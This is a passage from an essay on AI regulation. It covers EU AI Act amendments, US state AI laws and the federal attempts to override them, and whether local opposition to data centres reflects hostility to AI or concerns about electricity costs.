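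Other changes are permanent. Companies must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. An AI system that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as a safety part unless its failure would endanger people or property. More medium-sized companies can use simplified paperwork. The Commission may exempt AI in some products from particular duties if other laws protect people equally well.

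The same amendments tightened the AI Act in two ways. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems meant to produce images of child sexual abuse or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that weren't designed to produce such images but foreseeably do, if the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers to inspect and fine companies.

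The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the changes a missed opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and most of those demands remain. If they take effect on the new dates, the changes will look more like a pause in tightening than a reversal. A second postponement would suggest that the EU is quietly giving them up, which legislators may find easier than repealing them. Either way, the EU loosened some AI rules before they applied, so the claim that rules only ever tighten is wrong here.

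### State laws and attempts to override them

In the United States, most restrictions on AI, apart from export controls, come from the states. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It was supposed to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June after companies complained. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. A year later he signed a milder law that requires these developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

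The states are adding rules, though often weaker or later ones than first proposed. New York's law became more like California's during negotiations, an example of the copying between governments that Robin Hanson describes.

There is less evidence that AI laws lead states to restrict other technologies. Colorado passed its AI law a month after it became the first state to protect the data that companies collect from people's brains with devices such as headbands. Montana passed a similar law on brain data in 2025, the same spring it passed a "right to compute" law that limits the state's power to restrict computing, including AI. Montana's legislators evidently didn't need to restrict AI before they restricted the use of brain data.

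Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers proposed similar language that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

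In 2026 the proposals began to combine an override of state laws with new federal rules. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The override would apply to laws on developing AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

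By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a law would tighten the rules for a company that had faced none, and might loosen them for one that already had to follow the laws of several states. This combination resembles Eugene Volokh's suggestion of pairing a restriction with a concession to the other side.

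The failed overrides are some of the better evidence for a ratchet in AI rules. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and the AI industry wanted the override, but it still failed in the Senate. Yet the federal government's own AI rules lasted less than 15 months. President Biden made them by executive order in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. How easily a restriction loosens seems to depend a lot on its legal form, since a president can revoke an order alone, while changing a law takes majorities in both houses.

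Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), says this makes strong federal AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well, while those the industry supported did poorly. Federal AI rules have therefore loosened after one election and may tighten after the next, which is ordinary politics rather than a process that can only go one way.

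It is too early to tell from the elections whether AI regulation will spill over to other technologies. One possible test is how the new Congress treats nuclear licensing, which Congress had recently voted to speed up. If members who vote for an AI law then turn against the nuclear reforms, and give the AI law as their reason, critics of AI regulation will have a much stronger case.

### Why do people oppose data centres?

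Data centres are the most plausible American example of hostility to AI spreading to another technology. AI companies are paying for many of the new ones. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Much of the blocking and delay happened in places that had no AI law.

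Governments were restricting data centres well before most people worried about AI, and before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2019 Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for a year because they were taking up land and electricity. Singapore also stopped approving them that year, and resumed in 2022. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator adopted a policy that in practice ended new grid connections for data centres around Dublin.

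Cryptocurrency mines are another comparison, because they also hum all day and use a great deal of power. People near American mines complained about the noise and their electricity bills, much as people near data centres do now, so objections to such buildings don't have to come from fear of AI. In November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, New York State began a two-year halt on new permits for crypto mines that run on fossil-fuel power plants.

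Electricity bills are an issue in some places. PJM, the company that runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, pays power stations in advance to be available. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres, including planned ones, added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year beginning in June 2025. That is nearly $140 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it.

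Data centres don't raise bills everywhere. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that electricity prices had tended to fall, after inflation, in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. That may not continue where utilities have to build new power stations. People may also blame data centres for increases that have other causes, such as storm damage, but their worry is still about bills rather than AI.

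State rules on data centres also deal mainly with electricity. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a rule requiring large new data centres served by one power company to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Texas passed a law that allows the grid operator to cut off large new users in an emergency. The law also covers crypto mines and factories, so it was evidently not aimed at AI alone.

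Some people oppose data centres partly because they worry about AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly because he thought AI was developing too fast and without democratic control. Restricting data centres would indirectly restrict AI, since AI companies need the computers. But Sanders was worried about the lack of AI rules, so a law that regulated AI directly might weaken his case for stopping construction.

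Worries about AI and electricity bills have also become harder to separate. The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates from both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity prices that they blamed on data centres. Someone who dislikes AI for any of these reasons can do little about it in Washington but can speak at a planning meeting. Researchers could measure how much this matters by comparing opposition to AI data centres with opposition to warehouses or crypto mines of similar size in the same counties.

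If dislike of AI turned out to explain much of the opposition to data centres, it would also harm the hospitals, banks and video services that rent space in them. So far, restrictions seem to follow electricity supply more closely than dislike of AI. In December 2025, when public worry about AI was far greater than in 2021, Ireland's regulator reopened the grid to new data centres if they bring enough of their own generating capacity.
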